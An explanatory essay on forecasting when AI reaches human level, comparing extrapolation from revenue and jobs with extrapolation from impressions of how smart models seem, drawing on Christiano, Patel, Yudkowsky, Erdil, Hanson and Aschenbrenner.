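# Forecasting human-level AI from economic value or from how smart models seem

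## What the two methods are and what they try to predict

Forecasting human-level AI means estimating when artificial intelligence will be able to do nearly all cognitive work as well as a skilled person, at a competitive cost. Governments, investors and AI companies want such estimates. Since no such AI exists to examine, forecasters pick something they can observe about today's AI, look at how it has changed over several years, and extrapolate the trend.

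One method, *economic extrapolation*, projects AI capability by extending trends in revenue or in the tasks and jobs that AI performs. For example, if an AI company's sales have tripled every year, an analyst might calculate when, at that rate, they would equal the wages of all office workers.

*Impression-based extrapolation* projects AI capability by judging how smart successive models seem and extending the pattern. Someone who puts the same hard questions to every new model may decide that one answered like a good school pupil and the next like a university student, and conclude that the model two releases from now will answer like a professor. These judgements can be careful. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the writer Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people in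 every area) after asking it to start a profitable business and do original academic research. An impression like his becomes a forecast once somebody compares it with impressions of earlier models and extends the pattern.

In the October 2023 interview *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano, an AI safety researcher, what evidence would change his forecasts. Christiano compared the two methods and called both "pretty rough", but he thought trends would be easier to extend once AI systems were doing actual jobs.

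The AI they were discussing was GPT-4, which most people knew as a chatbot. AI in December 2026 is far more capable. By April, coding agents, which write and run software on their own, had "exploded in usefulness and popularity", according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a regular forecast from the AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). The independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about four-fifths of the speed-up (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). AI is still weaker at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2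 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In a second interview, Christiano now sees about a one-in-three chance of AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year, if developers do not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

### What any extrapolation needs

Suppose a town gets its water from a reservoir, and during a drought the council wants to know when the taps will run dry. A gauge on the dam shows that the water level has fallen ten centimetres a week for two months. The surface is now 1.2 metres above the mouth of the outlet pipe, so at that rate the taps will run dry in twelve weeks.

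The council needed four things to get that answer. It had a measure that comes out the same whoever takes it (the gauge reading), a regular past trend, and a known end point (the depth of the pipe). It also relied on a stable link between the gauge reading and what it wanted to predict, which was whether water would reach the taps.

The twelve-week estimate depends on every one of these. Without a gauge, the council can only go by how low the water looks from the shore. If the valley narrows towards the bottom, the level will drop faster for the same consumption, and a straight line through the past two months will give too late a date. If nobody remembers where the pipe is, one engineer may say a metre down and another three metres, and their dates will be twenty weeks apart even though they read the same gauge and accept the same trend. If silt is blocking the pipe, the taps can fail while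 the gauge still shows plenty of water.

Revenue is easier to measure than how smart a model seems, because companies count it in dollars. But nobody knows how much an AI company would be earning when AI reached human level, and sales depend on more than capability. Impressions of how smart a model seems have no unit, so it is hard to tell whether the latest improvement was as large as the one before, or how many more are needed to reach human level.

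Even forecasters who work with numbers throughout have trouble with the end point. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of what they call an Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than the AI. Their favourite method uses *uplift*, which is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2 and estimated that uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, doubles every five months. He set the end point at an uplift of 20. The added part must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the trend reaches the end point in May 2028. With an end point of 32, the median figure from the group's full model, it gets there three or four months later. A fairly large error in the end point therefore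 changes the forecast date only a little, provided that the trend is as steep as estimated and stays that way.

The same group also extends the trend in METR's *time horizons*. A time horizon is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs for it. Lifland and colleagues concede that they do not know which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. In April Kokotajlo had cut his own requirement from three years to one, which Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute to the impressiveness of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. The end point of the forecast therefore came from an impression, although METR had measured the trend. At the four-month doubling time he was then using, a constant trend reaches the lower requirement about six months sooner.

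### Four different end points

"When will AI match us?" can mean several things, and forecasters do not always specify which one they have in mind. Four end points come up again and again:

- *Human-level AI*, in the sense given at the start, is a matter of ability across nearly all cognitive work. Definitions differ over whom the AI has to match. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and its human authors checked, list one definition that asks for the level of a typical human in most professions and another that asks for the level of the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
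- A *drop-in replacement* is an AI that can take over a person's job without anyone reorganising the work around it. An AI might be clever enough for a job and still fall short of this, because the employer must first collect data, train the system further and change how the office runs. In 2023 Christiano told Patel that he put roughly even odds on this kind of labour still being necessary for a model with 100,000 times GPT-4's effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better methods).
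- *Full automation of AI research* concerns one occupation only. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues place it roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- *Most of world output* is an economic threshold: AI does the greater part of everything that people pay for. Reaching it takes physical production and willing customers as well as ability.

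Two forecasters who agree on every fact about the present can still differ by years if they choose different end points from this list. Suppose both believe that the AI industry sells $100 billion of services a year and that sales triple annually. The waiting time in years is log(E/R) ÷ log(g), where R is revenue now, E is revenue at the end point and g is the factor by which revenue grows each year. One forecaster thinks AI will be a drop-in replacement for most office staff when sales reach $1 trillion, and gets 2.1 years. The other chooses $60 trillion as the end point, about half of world output, and gets 5.8 years. If sales only double each year, the forecasts become 3.3 and 9.2 years, so slower growth widens the gap between them.

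Surveys produce much wider gaps. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of this 69-year gap is presumably the time employers would take to adopt machines that already work. Part of it comes from the wording of the questions, since framing the same definition differently can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

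Differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement about dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation Patel (2026) hosted in November, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave 2040 as his median for full automation. These dates are thirteen years apart, but they refer to different end points. When both estimated the probability that an intelligence explosion will yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Kokotajlo's was above 50% and Erdil's about 20%. This remaining disagreement is largely about whether AI can keep making itself much better with a fixed stock of computing power.

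Forecasters can also use the same model to predict the same end point. In the August update, three forecasters used their group's model to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. After each adjusted for what the model leaves out, their median dates were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. All three assumed that development would go as fast as is technically feasible. By 10 November, after METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought AI research would likely become fully automated during 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

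### Capability, usefulness, revenue and diffusion

The end points differ partly because they refer to different quantities, which people often lump together as "AI progress". *Capability* is what an AI can do when given a task under good conditions. *Usefulness* is what a person or firm gains from using it in real work, after accounting for its price and the work of briefing it and checking the results. *Revenue* is what customers pay the seller. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology to more users and uses once it works.

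Each can change while the others stay the same. For example, an AI that prepares tax returns might get 95 in every 100 right on a test. An accountant would still have to check them all, because nobody can tell beforehand which five are wrong, so she would save half her time instead of nearly all of it. If a rival company then sold an equally good product at a tenth of the price, the accountant would save as much time as before, but the first company's revenue would collapse. Over the next five years, thousands of other accountants might start using one of the two products, so use would grow enormously without any improvement in the AI.

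The gap between capability and usefulness misleads people who follow test scores more often than any other gap. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give three reasons for it: test designers often build benchmarks to compare new models with older ones rather than with people, they often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, adds that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which limits their productivity in real jobs, though Patel still expects superintelligence by 2030. Price also matters. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, point out that many tasks cannot justify the cost of Fable 5.2. A better but more expensive model may therefore not make AI any more useful for those tasks.

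So far, revenue has tracked capability to some extent. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. But it warns that revenue also depends on how much of its computing power a company devotes to serving customers, and on the margin it earns from them. A company that moved computers from research to serving customers could sell more without having built a better model.

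New technologies have historically spread slowly through the economy. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. They doubt that AI will take as long, because software spreads over the internet almost at once and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, they observe that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) goes further and argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he takes the prospect of self-improving AI seriously.

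A forecast's usefulness depends a good deal on whether the quantity it tracks suits the end point it predicts. Sales figures are fairly direct evidence about AI's share of world output, but much less direct evidence about the automation of AI research, because an AI that automated research inside its own developer would be doing work that no outside customer pays for. Public impressions would be no better a guide if the developer did not release the model.

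## The arguments about whether usefulness rises smoothly with intelligence

Economic extrapolation can give early warning of human-level AI only if AI becomes worth paying for well before it reaches that level. If AI earned almost nothing until it was nearly as capable as a person, and then took over most jobs within a year, forecasters would learn nothing from its revenue until that year. Impression-based extrapolation avoids this problem, because people can judge how smart a model seems even if nobody would hire it. Christiano and Patel debated both methods for about five minutes in their 2023 interview and touched on most of the points that still divide forecasters.

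### Christiano's case for watching jobs

Patel asked why Christiano gave only a 40% chance that by 2040 AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a whole star. Christiano answered that employers might need years to fit even a very capable model into their work, and that he could not tell how capable the next few generations of models would be. He put the chance that they would be smart enough at about half, and said he was more or less making the numbers up.

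Christiano had nothing good to extrapolate. AI developers can measure a model's *loss*, which is how badly it predicts the next word of a text, and extend the trend in loss to larger models. They can also compare their impressions of models of different sizes. But nobody knew what loss, or what sort of impression, would correspond to an AI that could do a researcher's work. Patel objected that it would be very strange if a much bigger model were not smarter. Christiano agreed that it would be smarter, but said the question was how smart it had to be to do that work.

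Patel then asked what could lower the 40% to 20% or raise it to 60%. Christiano said he would compare each new model with what he had expected of it and adjust his guess, although he thought people were "really bad at extrapolating" from this. He would also look at how much economic value AI was producing and how fast that was growing. Once AI systems were doing jobs, he said, a forecaster would only have to extrapolate from those jobs to others, rather than from a subjective impression of a chat to the automation of all research and development.

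Suppose AI takes over most of the work of translators one year, bookkeepers the next, and paralegals the year after. A forecaster can compare each occupation with the one before and make a reasonable guess about insurance underwriters. Someone who has only chatted with a model has no such intermediate cases and must judge from a good conversation when AI could automate a laboratory.

However, Christiano expected this evidence to come late. He thought that by the time there were nice trends in the jobs AI could do, the world would probably be one or two years from "the end of days". A reliable forecast at that point would still be useful, but it would not help a government that needs five years to prepare, and it could not have helped Christiano with his estimate for 2040.

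His argument also assumes that jobs are good units to count in. Erdil questioned this in another interview, Patel's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025). He said that travel agents spend only a small part of their time booking flights and hotels, the task they are best known for, so an AI that booked flights perfectly would not automate the job. If AI took over only the best-known task in each of twenty occupations, an analyst might count twenty jobs as automated, or none. Tests on samples of real paid work, which hardly existed in 2023, avoid some of this problem because they grade finished projects.

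### The chimpanzee objection

Patel doubted that economic value was the right thing to extrapolate. He asked Christiano to imagine chimpanzees gradually getting smarter until they reached the human level. They would be worth almost nothing to an employer until they were worth about as much as a human, so their earnings would stay near zero for a long time and then rise suddenly.

Christiano admitted that economic extrapolation was "not great", but he thought Patel was wrong about the chimps. He proposed a different thought experiment, in which intensely domesticated chimps keep the same bodies, try their best to be useful employees and slowly become more intelligent. He said these chimps would already be worth quite a lot, and their value would not jump from zero to something massive over one doubling of brain size. He allowed that it might over a tenfold increase, but chimp brains are already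 within a factor of ten of human ones.

If Christiano is right about domesticated chimps, forecasters will have growing revenue to extrapolate from well before AI reaches the human level. A willing but rather stupid AI would attract a few customers, and a slightly better one would attract more. Forecasting from how smart models seem would then lose some of its advantage, because there would be no long period in which AI improved but earned nothing.

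But Christiano also thought that chimps and humans were probably much closer in intelligence than successive AI models are. The gap might be smaller than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4, in which case AI could go from chimp level to human level in a single release. Its value could then shoot up within a year even if value rises smoothly with intelligence, because the new model would be so much more intelligent than the last. An economic forecaster would have one sales figure from before the release and one from after it, with no trend in between. For this reason Christiano expected a fairly abrupt change, despite his answer about the chimps.

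Patel asked whether this was an argument for relying much more on impressions. (The software-generated transcript has both men calling impressions the "objective" extrapolation, but they evidently said "subjective", the word Christiano uses a little later.) Patel had a point, because people can form an impression of every generation of models, including those too weak to sell. But big steps between generations also make it hard to forecast from impressions. If one generation covers more than the distance from chimp to human, a forecaster has to know the remaining distance to within a fraction of a generation to say whether the next model will be a clumsy assistant or a capable colleague.

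Christiano did not see where anyone got that kind of precision. He described a forecaster who finds GPT-4 pretty smart compared with GPT-3.5 and bets that four more jumps of that size will be enough, and he questioned why it should be four rather than two or eight. His own error bars were wide, but he had more sympathy with people who could not see how it would take longer than three years than with people who were sure it would not happen within eight.

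### When value climbs and when it jumps

Patel's flat line and Christiano's gradual climb correspond to different assumptions about how hard the world's paid tasks are. A toy model, which neither man used, illustrates the difference.

Suppose there are 100 tasks of equal value, each with a difficulty between 0 and 100. An AI starts with an ability of zero, gains 10 points a year, and can do every task whose difficulty is no higher than its ability. If the difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the AI can do 10 tasks after one year, 20 after two, and all of them after ten. After four years, an analyst who has only counted automated tasks can extend the line and correctly predict when the AI will be able to do all 100.

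The same AI could face a different set of tasks, with ten spread evenly from 0 to 80 and the other ninety between 80 and 90. After eight years of the same progress, it can do ten tasks. The analyst's line has risen by 1.25 tasks a year, which puts full automation another 72 years away, but it comes after one more year. Measuring the AI's ability directly would help, but the analyst could turn that measurement into a date only by knowing that the tasks clustered just below 90.

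According to Astral Codex Ten (2023), Tom Davidson, a researcher who has formally modelled the speed of AI progress, estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do them all. In the toy model with evenly spread tasks, this takes eight years. Three years would give an economic forecaster time to see a trend but not much time to act on it.

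An AI's economic value can also jump when it becomes more reliable. Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the job about 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Someone who tests single steps will find both versions right nearly every time, and may well miss the improvement that made the AI worth using for the job.

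| Reliability per step | 5-step job | 20-step job | 100-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

As reliability improves, AI's usefulness for any one job jumps steeply, but its total value climbs more gradually than any single column of the table because the economy contains both short and long jobs. AI becomes good at 5-step jobs first, then at 20-step jobs, and only much later at 100-step jobs. Human checking also makes less reliable AI useful. An AI with 90% reliability gets two steps out of 20 wrong on average, and if a person can easily spot and fix them, the AI is still well worth paying for. The all-or-nothing calculation applies when mistakes are hard to spot or have serious consequences.

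Driving is a good example of a task where mistakes can do serious harm. In a 2021 online discussion with Christiano and Cotra, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that does well in 99% of road situations and is "economically almost worthless". Christiano replied that GPT-3's main problem was being dumb, and that failing to cover every case mattered much less. Yudkowsky added that 99% cars could bring large gains in new cities with fenced roads and no other traffic, but part of his point was that nobody was building such cities. The value of an imperfect AI depends as much on whether people will reorganise their work around it as on its error rate.

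### The 2021 dispute

Yudkowsky has argued for many years that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone, and that it may arrive with little economic warning. Christiano disagreed about the warning in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while the world economy was growing by 3% to 4%, so the change would be obvious. *Heretical thoughts on AI* quotes the reasoning that before incredibly powerful AI there will be merely very powerful AI, enough for perhaps 50% annual growth, and that the gap between them is likely to be years.

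In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage and then debated it with Christiano, its author (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). They disagreed about chimps, as Patel and Christiano did two years later. Christiano's essay argues that chimps aren't useful because evolution didn't select for usefulness. A trait that isn't being selected for can change abruptly, as usefulness did in humans. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve steadily.

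Yudkowsky thought chimps were useless because their intelligence is not general. Evolution selected human ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear plants. He concluded that a fairly small change to a chimp-like brain must be able to open up a huge range of abilities at once, and that AI developers might come across such a change whatever they were aiming for. He also denied that an AI with 19 of the 20 crucial insights would have 95% of the final system's ability, let alone 95% of its effect on the world. For comparison, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of the ideas and a tenth of the transactions.

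His best example was the nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the ratio of each generation's size to that of the one before. Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons shrinks about 22,000-fold if the factor is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001. The two piles are almost identical, but an engineer who extrapolated from the output of the first would not predict the output of the second. An AI that can improve itself might cross a similar threshold.

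In a discussion with Yudkowsky and others, Christiano accepted that individual prototypes can improve abruptly but denied that important technologies usually do. He compared AI with computers, aeroplanes, cars and solar panels, which started out poor and improved as more people invested in them. He regarded nuclear weapons as the most extreme jump that was plausible. He argued that if AI could end the world out of nowhere, it should also sometimes create products worth $100 billion a year out of nowhere.

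Yudkowsky did not expect usefulness to rise smoothly with intelligence. He expected world GDP to stay on trend until shortly before the end of the world, because he thought regulation held back growth more than a lack of ideas did. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, for example, but then have to wait for regulators. In a follow-up discussion with Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman went through the American economy sector by sector and found plenty of room for AI under existing law. Warehouses and software development are lightly regulated, factories can move to friendly jurisdictions, and a licensed doctor or lawyer can relay an AI's advice. Shulman agreed with Yudkowsky that broadly human-level AI would bring an intelligence explosion in less than a year, but he expected AI to produce "tons of economic value" first.

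Both sides therefore expected the final stage of AI progress to be fast. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's answer to the chimp argument, but concludes that this makes a sudden takeoff only slightly more likely. It also notes that even his gradual takeoff is much faster than in any mainstream view. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher in the 2021 discussions, thought the two camps differed over whether a single underlying ability drives impact on the world. Yudkowsky thought one did, and that AI would go straight from lacking it to having it at human level or above. Christiano saw only increasingly general rules of thumb, with increasing impact.

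Even on Christiano's view, GDP would give little warning. He described total output as *x* + *y*, where *x* is what humans produce and *y* is what AI produces, with *y* growing faster. Suppose *x* stays at 100 while *y* starts at 1 and doubles every year. Total output grows by 1% in the first year and about 4% in the third, which looks like an ordinary economy. Growth reaches 14% in the fifth year and 39% in the seventh, when AI's output overtakes that of humans. Because *y* grows at a regular rate from the beginning, a forecaster who wants early warning should track AI's own output or revenue rather than GDP.

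### How the dispute looks in 2026

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find something to bet on and mostly failed. They did have a testable disagreement about a future Christiano described, in which trillions of dollars went into AI research and AI revenues were probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. They also discussed Codex, then OpenAI's new code-writing model. Christiano guessed that it would quickly reach some starting income below $10 million a year and then double annually. Even starting from $10 million, its income would be only $320 million a year after five years, and AI coding products have earned far more than that. Yudkowsky made no numerical forecast but warned that competition could keep sellers' earnings well below the value of what they sell.

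By 2026 AI companies' revenue had reached about 0.4% of US GDP, or somewhat over $100 billion a year. People who have revisited the dispute interpret this figure in opposite ways. Those who side with Yudkowsky find it surprisingly small. They argue that anyone who had seen a demonstration of today's coding agents in 2021, and heard that every business could buy them at a reasonable price, would have expected the world to look more different by now. Yudkowsky also made a better forecast than Christiano about AI's mathematical ability. He had given AI a higher chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. Christiano had said beforehand that this might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

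Christiano's supporters reply that 0.4% of GDP is a lot for an industry that was earning about $1 billion a few years ago, and that revenue has been tripling every year. Christiano seems to have expected revenue of more than $10 trillion before AI became able to take over the world, which now looks too high. But current revenue is within a factor of ten of $1 trillion, and Christiano has been closer if we measure the error in factors of ten.

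Some supporters of the gradual view turn this into a calculation. Suppose believers in a sudden jump thought AI's revenue before the jump could peak anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each factor of ten equally likely. That range spans six factors of ten, and revenue of $100 billion is past four of them, so they would have given revenue only a one-in-three chance of getting this far. Supporters of the gradual view would have been almost certain of it. The odds should therefore shift by a factor of three towards the gradual view, which would raise a 50% probability to 75%.

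The assumed range is the argument's weak point, because someone can believe in a threshold without having an opinion about what AI earns before reaching it. They may think that chatbots and coding agents will earn whatever their market allows, and that the system that crosses the threshold will work differently. Revenue figures cannot refute this view, but if it is right, they are no use for forecasting either. Christiano's own test is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. That remains undecided because neither doubling has happened.

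Capability may also rise without a matching rise in economic effects, which neither man predicted. *Heretical thoughts on AI* distinguishes a gradual takeoff with economic consequences from one without them. The economist Charles Jones expects something close to the second for the medium term. As Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises his argument, AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly but will add only modestly to economic growth for a decade or two. If Jones is right, forecasters who look for human-level AI in growth statistics will date it much too late, even though capability rises without any jump.

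### Erdil's case against extrapolating from present abilities

Erdil, who worked at Epoch AI at the time, rejected both methods for most long-range purposes. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), he argued that people who start from what AI can do now keep overlooking the abilities it does not have yet. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne wrote that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules. Deep learning, in which a system learns from examples, proved them wrong. Economists later described AI as a machine for making predictions, shortly before it began to write essays and produce pictures. A 2016 table of AI's important capabilities, by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, did not include programming, mathematics or reading comprehension.

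Erdil's main target was a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's rough reconstruction, AI could affect 20% of tasks, and automating 23% of those would be profitable, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 30% of labour costs on these tasks, and labour is half of their total cost, so they cost 15% less and productivity on them rises by about 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%. Erdil thought this was reasonable for slightly better chatbots. But he expected AI to learn many tasks over the ten years that it could not do in 2024, and the calculation omits them.

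Erdil started from the human brain, which he estimated performs about 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years of life are about 10^9 seconds, so 10^24 operations should be enough to train a system that does what an adult can do. AI developers already have that much computing power, and enough data for most tasks, but they lack the brain's learning algorithm. Physical limits imply that evolution used fewer than 10^45 operations to find it. Erdil estimated that humanity had used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations on its own search so far, and assumed that the total needed could lie anywhere from there to 10^45, with each factor of ten equally likely. He expected humanity's total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of the fifteen factors of ten between 10^30 and 10^45. That gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by then, which he halved to allow for errors in the model.

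Erdil's method also depends on a guess about the end point, and its result depends heavily on the upper limit chosen. The limit of 10^45 operations is the most evolution could have used, and no one knows how far below it the true requirement lies. If human researchers needed at most 10^36 operations, because they search more cleverly than evolution does, the same calculation would give 50% before any discount. Erdil thought the real probability was significantly higher than 10%, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

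Erdil's historical examples are also weaker evidence against extrapolation than they first appear. Frey and Osborne described what computers could do in 2013, and Acemoglu kept the list of tasks fixed. Neither extrapolated a trend in the number of tasks AI could do, which would have included new abilities as they arrived. Erdil's clearest case of extrapolation is Robin Hanson, an economist who in 2012 asked AI experts how far their fields had come towards human level in 20 years, and concluded that the rest would take a century or more. Hanson was extrapolating from the experts' impressions, so if an expert said "a tenth of the way" when the true answer was a fifth, the forecast would be another 180 years instead of 80.

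Erdil also departed from first principles when he had to give dates. He and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel in 2025 that no one could extrapolate a trend to full automation, because AI had automated so little of the economy that the trend would take centuries to reach it. Instead, they counted the abilities AI still lacked. In Besiroglu's view, AI had gained a major ability about every three years, such as complex games, language or abstract reasoning, and each had taken roughly a thousandfold increase in training compute. Further growth of perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold was still affordable, which by this count is enough for about one more ability. Besiroglu's list of what might be missing included acting independently, staying coherent over long periods, and fully understanding images and sound. Someone who divides that list into more abilities gets a later date from the same facts,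 so this forecast too is a judgement about how far AI seems to have come.

In a podcast, Erdil and Barnett reviewed forecasts that Erdil had made in November 2023. He had been too pessimistic about AI's mathematical ability, and he had expected AI companies to need ten years to reach annual revenues of $30 billion or $100 billion. The industry as a whole passed $100 billion in under three years. Erdil called revenue "a much more objective measure" than mathematical ability and said that its growth was probably the most informative development of the past year for him. He shortened his forecast for AI that can do any remote job from 40 years to 30, and has since shortened it again.

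Erdil's essay does allow extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, where he considered it the more reliable way to predict the rate of progress. In March 2025 he did not count remote work among these tasks. There were no good benchmarks for it, and he expected the systems of the time to perform very poorly on any that researchers built. AI can now do enough ordinary office work for Epoch and others to measure how much, so by Erdil's rule a trend in office work is better evidence today than it was when he wrote.

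## Judging progress by how smart models seem

A forecaster who predicts when AI will reach human level from how smart models seem has to judge how far AI has come, how long that took and how far it still has to go. Hanson, the economist whose extrapolation Erdil criticised, asked AI researchers for these judgements.

### From an impression to a date

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993 and returned in 2012 to a conference on probability in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that in twenty years the field had covered 5–10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues who had been in the field that long roughly agreed.

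If 20 years cover a fraction *f* of the distance, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years, which is 200 years for an answer of 10% and 400 years for 5%. Twenty of those years had already passed, so human-level AI would arrive between 2192 and 2392. Hanson concluded more loosely that there was probably at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries.

He kept putting the question to experts he met until 2017, and their answers differed enormously.

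| Field | Expert and year | Progress in 20 years | Years to go at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |

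Even Cardie's answer puts human-level language processing around 2093, which looks far too late given today's chatbots. It is also unclear how to turn these rows into a date for AI as a whole. One could use the date when the median field reaches human level, but AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, warns that a few fields might get there much earlier and be enough, and that some important fields might not exist yet. Large language models were one such field, and they improved AI's translation, analogies and general knowledge together, although Hanson's experts had rated such abilities separately.

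Assuming a constant pace distorts the forecast even more. Suppose research had covered 5% of the distance in 20 years while its pace doubled every five years. If the pace keeps doubling, the other 95% takes only another 21 years, and the forecast moves from 2392 to 2033. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, which summarises the earlier answers, found only one expert who had noticed acceleration. But the experts may not have meant that the pace was constant. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that some researchers expect steady exponential growth and do not think of it as acceleration. Experts asked in 2012 and 2013 *when* high-level machine intelligence would arrive gave a median of roughly 2040 to 2050, about a century and a half before Hanson's range begins.

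The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) used school years instead of percentages. He judged that AI had gone in four years from the level of a preschooler with GPT-2 to that of a smart high-schooler with GPT-4. Over that period, the computing power used for training had grown about 3.2-fold a year, and better algorithms had provided a similar gain. Together they multiplied effective computing power by about 10,000. Aschenbrenner expected this growth to continue and chatbots to turn into agents, so he predicted another jump of the same size by 2027. He called AGI by that year "strikingly plausible".

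Researchers can roughly measure growth in computing power, but Aschenbrenner had to rely on impressions for his claim that the first 10,000-fold increase took models from a preschooler's level to a high schooler's, and for his hope that the next would improve them as much. A critique on the website Lawfare lists the high-schooler comparison as the argument's first "leap of faith".

A different grade for GPT-4 would change the forecast date a great deal. If a preschooler is 4, a smart high-schooler 17 and an experienced professional 30, then on Aschenbrenner's reading AI gained 13 years of mental age between 2019 and 2023 and has 13 to go. At the same rate, it reaches the professional's level in 2027. Someone who thought GPT-4 reasoned like a ten-year-old would see a gain of 6 years, with 20 to go, and would forecast 2036.

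Impressions also affect forecasts that look more technical. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 in the same update where he cut his time-horizon requirement from three years to one. That cut accounts for about six months of the shift, or around a third. Kokotajlo and colleagues also list measured reasons for the change, such as results for new models and a shorter estimate of the doubling time. But they name no test that Claude Opus 4.6 had passed to justify the lower requirement, and their list includes no similar cut by Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland, who could look at the same model.

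### How Patel changed his mind

Patel has published the reasons for his forecasts several times since 2025, so readers can follow how his impressions affected them. He explained his doubts in a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast by tidying transcripts, picking clips and writing essays with him. These were short tasks with text as both input and output, and he rated the models "5/10" at them.

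Patel thought the models' main problem was that they did not learn on the job. He compared them to saxophone students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends him away and the next student has to play from written instructions. Human editors, by contrast, improve because they notice small things and remember them. Patel gave AI a 50% chance of doing a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and a 50% chance of learning on the job as well as a human by 2032.

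Other people saw the same weaknesses and explained them differently. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied beneath the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that in software engineering, models usually failed because they were bad agents or just confused, and that an inability to learn on the job seldom held them back. Another commenter, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed that on-the-job learning mattered but expected AI to have it by the end of 2028, because AI that could write code would speed up the research needed to achieve it. An impression that a model is half good enough therefore doesn't show how long the other half will take, which depends on what is missing and on which people or AI systems will be working on it.

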